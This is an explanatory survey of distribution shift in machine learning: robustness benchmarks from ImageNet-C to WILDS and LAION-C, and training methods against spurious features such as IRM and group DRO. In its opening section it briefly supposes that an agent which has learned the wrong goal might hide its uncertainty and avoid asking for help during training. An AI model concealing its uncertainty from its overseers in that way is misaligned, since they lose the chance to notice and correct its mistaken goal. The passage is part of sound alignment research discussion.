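The delivery robot described earlier learned to take parcels to the lift because the mailroom was next to it. Suppose it predicts success with 98% confidence on every trip, and 98% of its trips in the first building succeed, so its calibration error is zero. In the second building, where the mailroom is at the far end of the corridor, it again predicts 98% and reaches the lift on 98% of its trips. It is still perfectly calibrated if success means reaching the lift, but if success means delivering the parcel, its calibration error is 98 points because no parcels reach the mailroom.

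Recalibrating the robot in the first building would not help, because both standards gave the same results there. An ensemble would help only if some of its members had learned to go to the mailroom, but all of them may have learned to go to the lift if it is the easier landmark. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might notice a new corridor, but the corridor may not look unusual, and such detectors were poor at catching this kind of failure in the video game CoinRun. Labels from the second building would expose the problem at once, but developers usually lack them.

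A language model can also have difficulty judging its own answers, because the false belief that produced a wrong answer can lead the model to rate it as true. Kadavath and colleagues found that answers written by smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge. They suggested that a model's own answers may be close to the limit of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The Berkeley agenda proposes training agents to stay uncertain about the objective. A robot that still considers both the lift and the mailroom possible destinations has a reason to ask when the two are in different places. Training doesn't produce this uncertainty by default, because an agent needs only one goal that earns the reward. The proposal also has to work during training, because an agent that already has the wrong goal might hide its uncertainty and avoid asking for help.

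## Benchmarks for shift in image classification, from ImageNet-C to WILDS

For some new settings, researchers have built shared benchmarks, which are labelled test sets that differ from the usual training data in a known way. Most of the early ones extend ImageNet. Many groups had already released classifiers trained on ImageNet, so anyone with a new test set could compare dozens of models without training one.

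### Altered photographs

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by distorting ImageNet's validation photographs with software. It covers 15 kinds of corruption in four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital effects (such as pixelation and JPEG compression). Each kind has five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered copies of each photograph. The software also varies the effect where possible, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image.

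Fog hides objects more than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates for different corruptions are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the error rate on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E_model(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c).

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

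Suppose a newer network's error averages 53% over the five severities of fog, and AlexNet's averages 70%. The newer network's corruption error for fog is then 53/70, or 76%. But its error on clear photographs was also lower, at 24% against AlexNet's 44%, so fog added 29 percentage points to its error and only 26 to AlexNet's. The relative corruption error is the ratio of these increases, 29/26, or 112%.

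Real networks showed the same pattern. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105%. It made fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images because its error rate on clean images was lower, even though corruption raised its error rate slightly more. Some larger networks improved on both measures. ResNeXt-101 had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

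Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training on the 15 corruptions and supplied four extra ones for tuning. Earlier studies had found that training on one type of blur does not prepare a network for other types, so a model trained on the test corruptions would look more robust than it is.

### Newly collected photographs

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to build a new test set with no shift at all, unlike the easily visible shift that distortion software makes. Researchers had tuned models on the same test images for almost a decade, so the models might have come to fit those particular images. To check, the team repeated the original collection process. They searched Flickr for images uploaded in about the same period as the originals, then showed crowd workers grids of 48 candidates and asked them to select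 the ones that contained a given class. The result, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images.

Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet test set than on the original. The best model on the original set fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each extra point of accuracy on the original set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, whereas newer models would have gained little on the new set if they had been overfitting to the original images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and traced much of the difficulty to how often crowd workers had selected each image as matching its label.

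| How Recht and colleagues chose the images | Average share of workers selecting an image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the selection rates of the original set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from images that at least 70% selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers drew all three versions from the same pool of photographs and reviewed each one to remove wrong labels. Yet accuracy varied by 14 points depending on the version, about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and its closest equivalents. The size of the headline drop is also in doubt. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites a later analysis by Logan Engstrom and others, which found statistical biases in the construction of ImageNetV2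 and put the corrected drop at 3.6%.

Other test sets deliberately change more. For ObjectNet, crowd workers photographed objects with controls on background, object rotation and viewpoint, so a classifier cannot rely on objects appearing in their usual place or the usual way up (*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, 2021). ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) mention a reanalysis that questioned some of ObjectNet's labels but still found a substantial drop in accuracy after allowing for them.

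ImageNet-Sketch replaces photographs with line drawings. ImageNet-R, which *The Many Faces of Robustness* introduced, has 30,000 images of 200 classes in many styles, including paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos and origami. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to leave out paintings and drawings, so these styles were rare in the training data. ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs of the 200 classes and 63.9% of the ImageNet-R images. ImageNet-R also includes the drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, except for mirrored duplicates, completely black images and a wrongly collected "pirate ship" class.

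ImageNet-A is a set of photographs chosen because a model misclassifies them. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded labelled photographs from Flickr, the wildlife site iNaturalist and elsewhere. They discarded every image that ResNet-50 classified correctly or for which it gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often any one misclassification could appear, and picked clear images by hand. The filter reduced 81,413 dragonfly photographs to 8,925, the limit on repeated misclassifications reduced those to 1,452, and the selection by hand left 80.

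The finished set has 7,500 images in 200 classes. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, classified about 2% of them correctly, while the researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90%. The mistakes suggested that classifiers relied on spurious features. For example, they associated snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds.

A test set built from images that one model misclassified is hardest for similar models. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50, which was used to filter ImageNet-A, scored close to chance on it. Above ResNet-50's level, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. On test sets collected without such a filter, accuracy initially dropped less, but later models recovered the loss more slowly.

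### Shifts from real deployments

Koh and colleagues built WILDS from shifts that had caused trouble in actual applications. They required each of its ten datasets to have a large drop in performance, a realistic scenario, and training data from several sources, with each example marked by source. The last condition gives a method some chance of learning what varies between sources, such as hospitals or cameras, and what stays the same.

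**Camelyon17** consists of about 456,000 patches cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients at five hospitals. The model has to decide whether a patch contains a tumour. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) specifies that the label refers only to the central 32 by 32 pixels of each 96 by 96 patch. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the tuning data and the fifth the test data. The hospitals differ in their patients, scanners and, above all, how they stain the tissue.

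The metric is accuracy, which is reasonable because half the patches contain a tumour. Guessing would score 50%. A standard network correctly classified 93.2% of new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% of patches from the fifth hospital. Accuracy on the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across training runs that differed only in their random starting point, so a three-point gain over a few runs may be due to chance.

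**iWildCam** contains about 203,000 photographs from 323 camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that ecologists leave in the wild. The model has to identify which of 182 species each photograph shows. According to *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), 243 cameras supply the training data, 32 the tuning data and 48 the test data. A new camera has a different background, angle and light, but it also captures a different mix of animals, so this is not a pure covariate shift.

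Accuracy would be a poor score for iWildCam. If 990 of 1,000 photographs show deer and ten show leopards, a model that always answers "deer" is 99% accurate. WILDS instead uses macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. This model's F1 score is 99.5% for deer and 0% for leopards, which gives a macro F1 of just under 50%. Koh and colleagues chose macro F1 because ecologists most need to count rare and endangered species correctly. On iWildCam, a standard network's macro F1 was 47.0% for the training cameras and 31.0% for new ones.

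These results come from Koh and colleagues, for models trained in the standard way on five of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | What the test changes | Score | In-distribution | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| iWildCam | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Demographic group mentioned | Accuracy, worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
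| FMoW (land use from satellites) | Year and region | Accuracy, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Py150 (code completion) | Code repository | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The in-distribution column needs careful reading. If wheat grows more densely in North America than in Europe, a model trained on European fields will count American wheat badly, but so might a model trained on American fields. Isolating the effect of the shift requires comparing two models on the same test data, one of which was trained on similar data. Koh and colleagues did this for FMoW and several other datasets. For Camelyon17, the table compares different hospitals, and that comparison alone can't rule out that the fifth hospital's slides are harder. This is less of a problem for iWildCam, because the researchers divided hundreds of cameras at random. For CivilComments, 92.2% is the average over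 all comments.

WILDS also can't measure how often real shifts do harm, because it includes only shifts that caused a large drop in performance. Koh and colleagues list several shifts they examined and left out because performance barely fell, including object recognition for self-driving cars in new places and reviews of new kinds of products.

Among the remaining datasets, three training methods designed for distribution shift clearly beat standard training only on CivilComments. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* tested methods that adapt a trained model to unlabelled test images. These methods helped on Camelyon17, where each test set comes from a single new hospital, but not on FMoW or a dataset of cell images, whose test sets mix many sources.

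### Whether gains on altered images carry over

Building a test set from new photographs takes a lot of work. Graduate students worked for months on ImageNet-A, while software can corrupt an existing dataset with almost no human effort. Corrupted images can substitute for new photographs only if robustness to synthetic shifts, which researchers make by altering existing images, carries over to natural shifts, which occur in newly collected, unaltered images.

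Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness to synthetic corruptions mostly does not carry over to natural shifts. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and separated robustness from general accuracy. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the shifted data, but it lost 14 points while the first lost 5. They therefore measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's OOD accuracy exceeds the level expected from its ordinary accuracy, based on the trend among standard models.

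They then compared effective robustness on synthetic shifts with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Many methods had made models robust to corruption, but few of these models showed much effective robustness on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. The main exception was training on much more data, which at best cut the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 points. People do about equally well on ImageNetV2 and the original, so a perfect classifier's accuracy should not drop.

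*The Many Faces of Robustness* disputed this conclusion with new natural test sets. One contains 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr, and every method that had helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. The researchers also introduced DeepAugment, which makes extra training images by passing photographs through an image-processing network with randomly altered internal values. They combined it with AugMix, which layers simple operations such as shifting the image and reducing its colours. Neither method uses ImageNet-C's corruptions or adds artwork, but together they cut the error rate on ImageNet-R by more than ten percentage points.

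| Training of ResNet-50 | Error on ordinary photographs | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Pretraining on about ten times more labelled data | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |

The gap between the two columns is a poor measure on its own. In the adversarial training row, it shrank from 56 points to 43.5 only because the model had become much worse on ordinary photographs.

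The same study also found natural shifts on which these methods failed. Networks trained to recognise types of business from pictures of shopfronts in North America had an error rate of 27.2% on similar pictures and 56.7% on pictures from France, where buildings look different. AugMix lowered the French figure to 55.4%, and DeepAugment alone raised it to 59.1%. Testing on pictures from older cameras or earlier years made little difference to any of the networks' error rates. On photographs of clothing with changes in size, angle and zoom, no method did much better than its accuracy on ordinary photographs predicted.

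The two sides disagree more about what to conclude from the results than about the results themselves. Taori and colleagues analysed ImageNet-R and found that DeepAugment with AugMix had 11.2 points of effective robustness on it. They had also found that a synthetic method, adversarial training, helped on one of their own natural shifts. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore tiny changes to pixels, and it gave positive effective robustness on neighbouring video frames that look nearly identical to people. It still tended to lower accuracy on those frames because it lowered accuracy in general.

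Gains seem to carry over when the synthetic alteration disturbs the same features as the natural shift. DeepAugment scrambles textures, and an embroidered dog lacks a real dog's texture, so a network that relies less on texture classifies both kinds of image more accurately. But scrambled textures give a network no information about what a French pharmacy looks like. This explanation fits the results of both studies, though neither tested it directly. It suggests that ImageNet-C is a fair test of robustness to blur and texture changes but a poor guide to robustness in general.

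### How ImageNet-C wore out

ImageNet-C worked as a test of unfamiliar inputs because ImageNet contains few blurred or noisy photographs. Later models were trained on web images, which include many of both. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a large public set of web images, and easily found examples resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean that a model handles unfamiliar images well, or only that its training data included similar corruptions. Web data also overlap with the benchmarks that change an image's style.

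To restore the test, Li and colleagues designed six distortions too artificial to be common on the web:

- **Mosaic** rebuilds the image from small pictures of matching colour.
- **Glitched** shifts strips of the image sideways and displaces its colours.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image as bent line segments.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- **Stickers** pastes patches of other images on top.
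- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

Each distortion in LAION-C has five intensities, and the dataset contains over 130,000 images in 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "boat". Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models. Average accuracy on a matching 16-class version of ImageNet-C stayed near or above 60% even for severe corruption. On LAION-C, average accuracy was much lower and the models' scores varied more.

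Familiar images can also be hard to classify, so difficulty alone doesn't make a test OOD. Li and colleagues therefore also measured how far each benchmark was from the web images, using a standard method that compares the features a trained network extracts from each set. LAION-C was about 70 units away and ImageNet-C about 40.

A distortion might also destroy the information needed to recognise the object. To check this, one large model was trained on over 336,000 distorted images, which the benchmark's rules normally forbid. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so many of the images it had failed on were still recognisable in principle.

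They also tested people under laboratory conditions. Nineteen observers completed 11,400 trials and earned a bonus for doing well. In each trial, they had 2.5 seconds to view an image and 2 seconds to choose a class. The best models matched the best observers on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, although the observers did better on the strongest vertical lines. The best model was far ahead on the other three distortions. A few years earlier, people had easily outperformed every model on distorted images.

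The comparison favours the models somewhat, because it uses the best of 58 models in each condition and the best of only 19 people, who had little time. But the margins on stickers, shapes and checkerboards were large, and these distortions were probably new to the models. Better scores in recent years therefore seem to reflect real progress with unfamiliar inputs as well as familiarity with the old tests. The models do not appear to have become more like people, since they and the observers tended to fail on different images. Li and colleagues suspect that the models use background pixels.

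### Vision-language models in 2026

Newer benchmarks test vision-language models, which take images and text as input. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applies 49 kinds of alteration, in 133 settings, to the images in two sets of multiple-choice questions. It tests 11 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading commercial systems.

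How bad an image looked to a person only weakly predicted how much it lowered the models' scores. On MMBench, a set of questions that mostly test perception, severe darkening reduced scores by 1.6 points on average, while the mildest frosted-glass blur reduced them by 8.1. Enlarging and warping the image caused the largest drops, up to 34 points. Turning the image upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 corruptions did at full strength. ImageNet-C's five severity levels are based on the idea that a more distorted image is harder, which holds less well across different kinds of distortion.

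A language model may also answer without using the image, so Saxena and colleagues tested the models again with the images removed. One small model's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 40.2% on MMBench, but only from 31.5% to 24.4% on MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-level questions. Corrupting the MMMU-Pro images slightly improved this model's average score, but that is weak evidence of robust vision because the model was hardly using the images. Saxena and colleagues therefore also report each drop caused by corruption as a share of what the images had contributed, where 100% means that a corrupted image helps no more than having no image.

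In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) asked again whether one kind of robustness brings another. They tested 22 models on ImageNet-A, photographs with misleading words attached (such as a cat labelled "dog"), and generated pictures of animals in odd scenes. Versions of CLIP with extra training against adversarial attacks did worse than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-A and the photographs with misleading words. SigLIP2, a newer family of models, did best in nearly all the classification tests.

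### What the scores record

All of these benchmarks score a model by how often its answer matches a label, on the assumption that the label is still correct after the shift. For ImageNet-C and LAION-C, software copies the label from the original photograph. For ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R, people checked each image against the original class definitions. In WILDS, the tumour images come from different hospitals, but the definition of "tumour" stays the same.

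The assumption that altering an image leaves the correct answer unchanged is usually sound, but it can fail. In VLM-RobustBench, inverting the colours lowered models' scores on MMBench by 10.1 points. Inversion changes the correct answer to a question about the colour of a car, but the scoring still uses the original answer. The same problem affects questions about what is on top in a picture turned upside down. Some of the lost points may therefore be correct answers marked wrong.

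Checking a model's answer against a label also doesn't show why the model went wrong. A classifier that labels a snowy scene "shovel" may have recognised the snow correctly but learned the wrong rule about it, or it may have been unable to make out anything in the picture, and either case counts as one error. Under the same kind of scoring, a delivery robot that crashes into a glass door and one that stacks every parcel beside the lift would both get zero.

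## Training methods meant to ignore spurious features

A classifier that labels an image "shovel" whenever it contains snow relies on a spurious feature. The usual illustration is a thought experiment that *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) used to motivate a new training method. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can do well on such photographs by labeling green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels, but it will then misclassify a cow on a beach.

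In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds, in which the background is a spurious feature. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, appear against water, and 95% of landbirds appear against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

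A classifier that used only the background would be right 95% of the time on such data. A ResNet-50 network trained in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 97.3% on new images, weighted to match the training mix, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

### Why several rules fit the same data

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave this behaviour its common name, shortcut learning. Geirhos and colleagues pointed out that many predictors may do well on new data of the same kind as the training data, but only some match the solution the developer intended.

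D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguished two reasons why training can produce the wrong predictor. In the first, which they call a structural failure, the spurious feature carries information that the rest of the input lacks. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions that they judged cancerous, and a network trained on the photographs came to rely on the ink. The doctors may have known things that the photographs do not show, in which case even the best possible predictor for that data would use the ink.

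In other cases, the reliable features are sufficient, but nothing in the training data favours them over spurious ones. If every cow in the photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a rule based on animal shapes and a rule based on backgrounds will both classify those photographs perfectly. D'Amour and colleagues call such a training process underspecified, by analogy with a system of equations that has many solutions because it has more unknowns than equations. The case of the delivery robot that learned to go to the lift is similar, although whether a spurious feature is the same as a wrong goal is a separate question.

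Networks trained in the same way can fail in different ways, which structural failures alone would not explain. D'Amour and colleagues trained models repeatedly on the same data, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed that sets a network's starting parameters. The models were about equally accurate on held-out data but behaved differently on stress tests. These tests measured accuracy on particular groups, used shifted data such as noisy images, or changed one aspect of an input to see whether the answer changed. The differences appeared in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. The tumour classifiers in WILDS, whose accuracy on a new hospital varied widely between training runs, may be another example.

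A developer therefore can't use held-out accuracy to choose among these models. But avoiding the spurious feature need not reduce accuracy on familiar data when the problem is underspecification, whereas it does in a structural failure.

### Invariant risk minimization

Developers usually pool and shuffle their data before training. Arjovsky and colleagues argued that this destroys useful information. Suppose 80% of the cow photographs from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and grass varies between countries, but the shape of a cow does not. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) treats the two sets as separate environments and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in both.

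The method splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. If Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, the ideal objective is to

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every environment.

This is hard to solve, because checking the condition means training a separate classifier for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the condition with a penalty:

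Σₑ Rₑ(Φ) + λ Σₑ (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)².

Here Φ is the whole model, and w is a number that multiplies its output. If making the model slightly more or less confident would reduce its loss in some environment, the slope of that loss with respect to w is not zero, and the objective adds a penalty. The weight of the penalty is λ.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Colour predicts it 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test environment, the relation reverses, so colour predicts the label only 10% of the time.

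A model that uses only colour should be 80% confident in the first environment and 90% confident in the second. No single confidence level is right for both, so its penalty can't be zero. A model that uses only shape should be 75% confident in both environments, so it can avoid the penalty.

| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
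| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

The setup is designed to cause this failure, since colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments. Concentrating on the environment with the highest error therefore would not help either.

IRM makes strong assumptions about the training environments. The developer has to know which environment each example came from, and the reliable features must relate to the label in the same way everywhere. The usefulness of the spurious feature must also vary between environments, so two random halves of one dataset would not work. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance in the training environments carries over to new ones, but only for linear models, and the number of training environments required grows with the size of the representation.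 They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models such as neural networks, although two environments were enough for Colored MNIST.

The practical penalty is also weaker than the ideal condition because it checks only whether rescaling the output would help, and some models pass without being invariant. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduced the coloured digits to two yes/no features and found cases where this kind of penalty leads to a worse predictor than ordinary training. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original IRM code on another set of coloured digits. In one version, each class had two colours in a 60:40 ratio in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ordinary training, although a model trained on grey digits worked perfectly.

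### Group distributionally robust optimization

If the developer already knows the spurious feature, a more direct method is available. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) divides the training data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over models θ the maximum over groups g of the average loss of θ on group g.

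Waterbirds has four groups. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and updates the model using the weighted losses. The trained model doesn't need an image's group label to classify it.

Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO often achieved little with large networks trained in the usual way. Such a network can memorise its training images, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce in the worst one. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which few men are blond, ordinary training and group DRO both had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group when predicting hair colour.

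The remedy was strong regularization, which prevents the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues either penalized large parameters far more than usual or stopped training early. Their results on Waterbirds follow.

| Regularization | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
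| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

A network that can't memorise the exceptions has to get some training images wrong. Ordinary training lets these errors fall on the rare group, because it hardly affects the average loss, whereas group DRO limits errors on that group. The smallest group still had the largest gap between training and test accuracy, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a constant. The added term is larger for small groups, so training gives them more weight. Under the strong penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

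Much of the benefit on Waterbirds came from balancing the groups. In a comparison with more tuning, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with fixed weights that made all groups count equally, and 91.4% with group DRO, which adjusts the weights during training. That adjustment mattered more in a language task in which a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another and may rely on words such as "never". There, worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with fixed weights, slightly below ordinary training, and 77.7% with group DRO.

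The main limitation is that someone has to identify the spurious feature and label it in the training data. The labels can be imperfect. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label in CelebA with one for whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups. They also tuned their Waterbirds models on images with balanced backgrounds, but a developer may have only images with the same bias as the training data.

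### Augmentation and domain alignment

Data augmentation, which means training on altered images, can also discourage a model from using spurious features. For example, randomly changing the colour of digits would make colour useless for identifying them. The developer has to guess which alterations remove the spurious features and leave the useful ones.

Domain alignment trains a network to produce features with similar distributions in every domain, where a domain is a source of data such as a hospital or a style of picture. One method, DANN, trains a second network to guess the domain from the features and trains the main network to prevent this. Another, CORAL, matches the features' averages and how they vary together. Alignment can remove differences between domains that should remain. For example, if one country's photographs contain more cows, features that identify cows should be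 more common there. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) note in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that alignment often performs poorly when the training data contain spurious correlations or there are few examples from the new setting.

### DomainBed

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of such methods, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods under equal conditions. Its test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each with several domains. PACS, for instance, consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. For each dataset, the paper held out each domain in turn, training on the others and testing on the one held out.

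The researchers tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, for each method and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They selected among the 20 combinations in three ways: by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, by accuracy when each training domain was left out in turn, and by accuracy on images from the test domain. A developer could not use the last option, since the test domain stands for data that nobody has seen yet.

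| Method | Selected on training domains | Selected by leaving domains out | Selected on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| Best of the eight alternatives | 67.2% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by as much as one point on average. Ordinary training also outscored the best published results on four standard datasets, with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, for example. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning explained its high scores, and noted that these might also help some of the competing methods.

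WILDS gave a similar result, with a clear gain only on its dataset of toxic comments. As in Waterbirds, the score on that dataset depends on the worst group, and developers know in advance which groups to protect. In DomainBed, group DRO used whole domains as its groups, which removed its main advantage, information about the spurious feature.

### Why the methods did not help

One reply to DomainBed is that its settings were chosen badly. On Colored MNIST, averaged over three test domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0% with settings selected on the training domains. With settings selected on the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. A model that uses colour does better on held-out images from the training domains, so selecting by that accuracy favours the models IRM is meant to avoid. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete unless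 it specifies how to choose its settings.

On the datasets other than Colored MNIST, however, IRM averages about 69% even with selection on the test domain, almost two points below ordinary training. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that the added penalties may be the cause, because they may make a model fit the training data less well and then do worse everywhere. It proposes minimising the penalty only among models that already fit the training data as well as possible.

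Another reply is that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, changing the domain alters how the images look but probably not their correct labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves asked why anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to recognise cartoons, when collecting some labelled cartoons would be easier. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that average scores also hide large subsets of images on which spurious features do harm.

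The environments may also be too few or too alike. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, worked out what a method needs in a simplified setting with linear relations and Gaussian data. If the spurious features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, no amount of data can identify them. If the relation varies by an amount γ, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

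k(d − k) / (mγ²),

where d is the number of feature dimensions, k is the number of reliable ones and m is the number of environments. Multiplying by m gives a total that does not depend on the number of environments, but doubling the difference between them cuts it to a quarter. In a simulation, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of reliable features that the method found from 20% to 100%.

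The formula assumes that the environments differ in enough directions to expose every spurious feature. Zhou and colleagues prove a sufficient condition that requires more environments than spurious dimensions. PACS has three training environments, and photographs may have many more spurious dimensions. Fewer environments can be enough if the spurious features have a simpler structure.

Even with suitable data, finding the reliable features may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues constructed problems in which an exhaustive search would find the reliable feature from a manageable number of examples, but no efficient algorithm could, if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. These are worst cases, and the assumption is unproven. The paper also describes conditions under which efficient methods work, such as when the correlations of spurious features visibly change between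 environments while those of reliable features stay stable.

Their experiments on real images suggest that better data can matter more than the choice of method. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with a strong shared bias was 68% for ordinary training, 74% for IRM and 79% for group DRO. Without the shared bias, accuracy rose to 84%, 86% and 87%. But removing the bias also made the background less useful as a shortcut, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of more varied environments.

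### Spurious features in vision-language models

Group DRO needs a list of spurious features, and nobody can compile one for a model trained on much of the web. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore started with 11,225 multiple-choice image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They used GPT-4o and human reviewers to find errors that a spurious feature might explain. In one example, the model answers that the weather is rainy because a person is holding an umbrella, although the sun is visible.

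To check each explanation, they generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it. They kept a case only if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This left 124 cases, most of which involved objects that often appear together or one object that dominated the scene.

On the original images, all 15 models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, and the best reached 37.9%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored between 64% and 85%. The low scores are partly due to selection, because the original images were all ones that GPT-4o had got wrong. On the generated images with the spurious feature, the best model, o4-mini, scored 51%, compared with 82% on ordinary questions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

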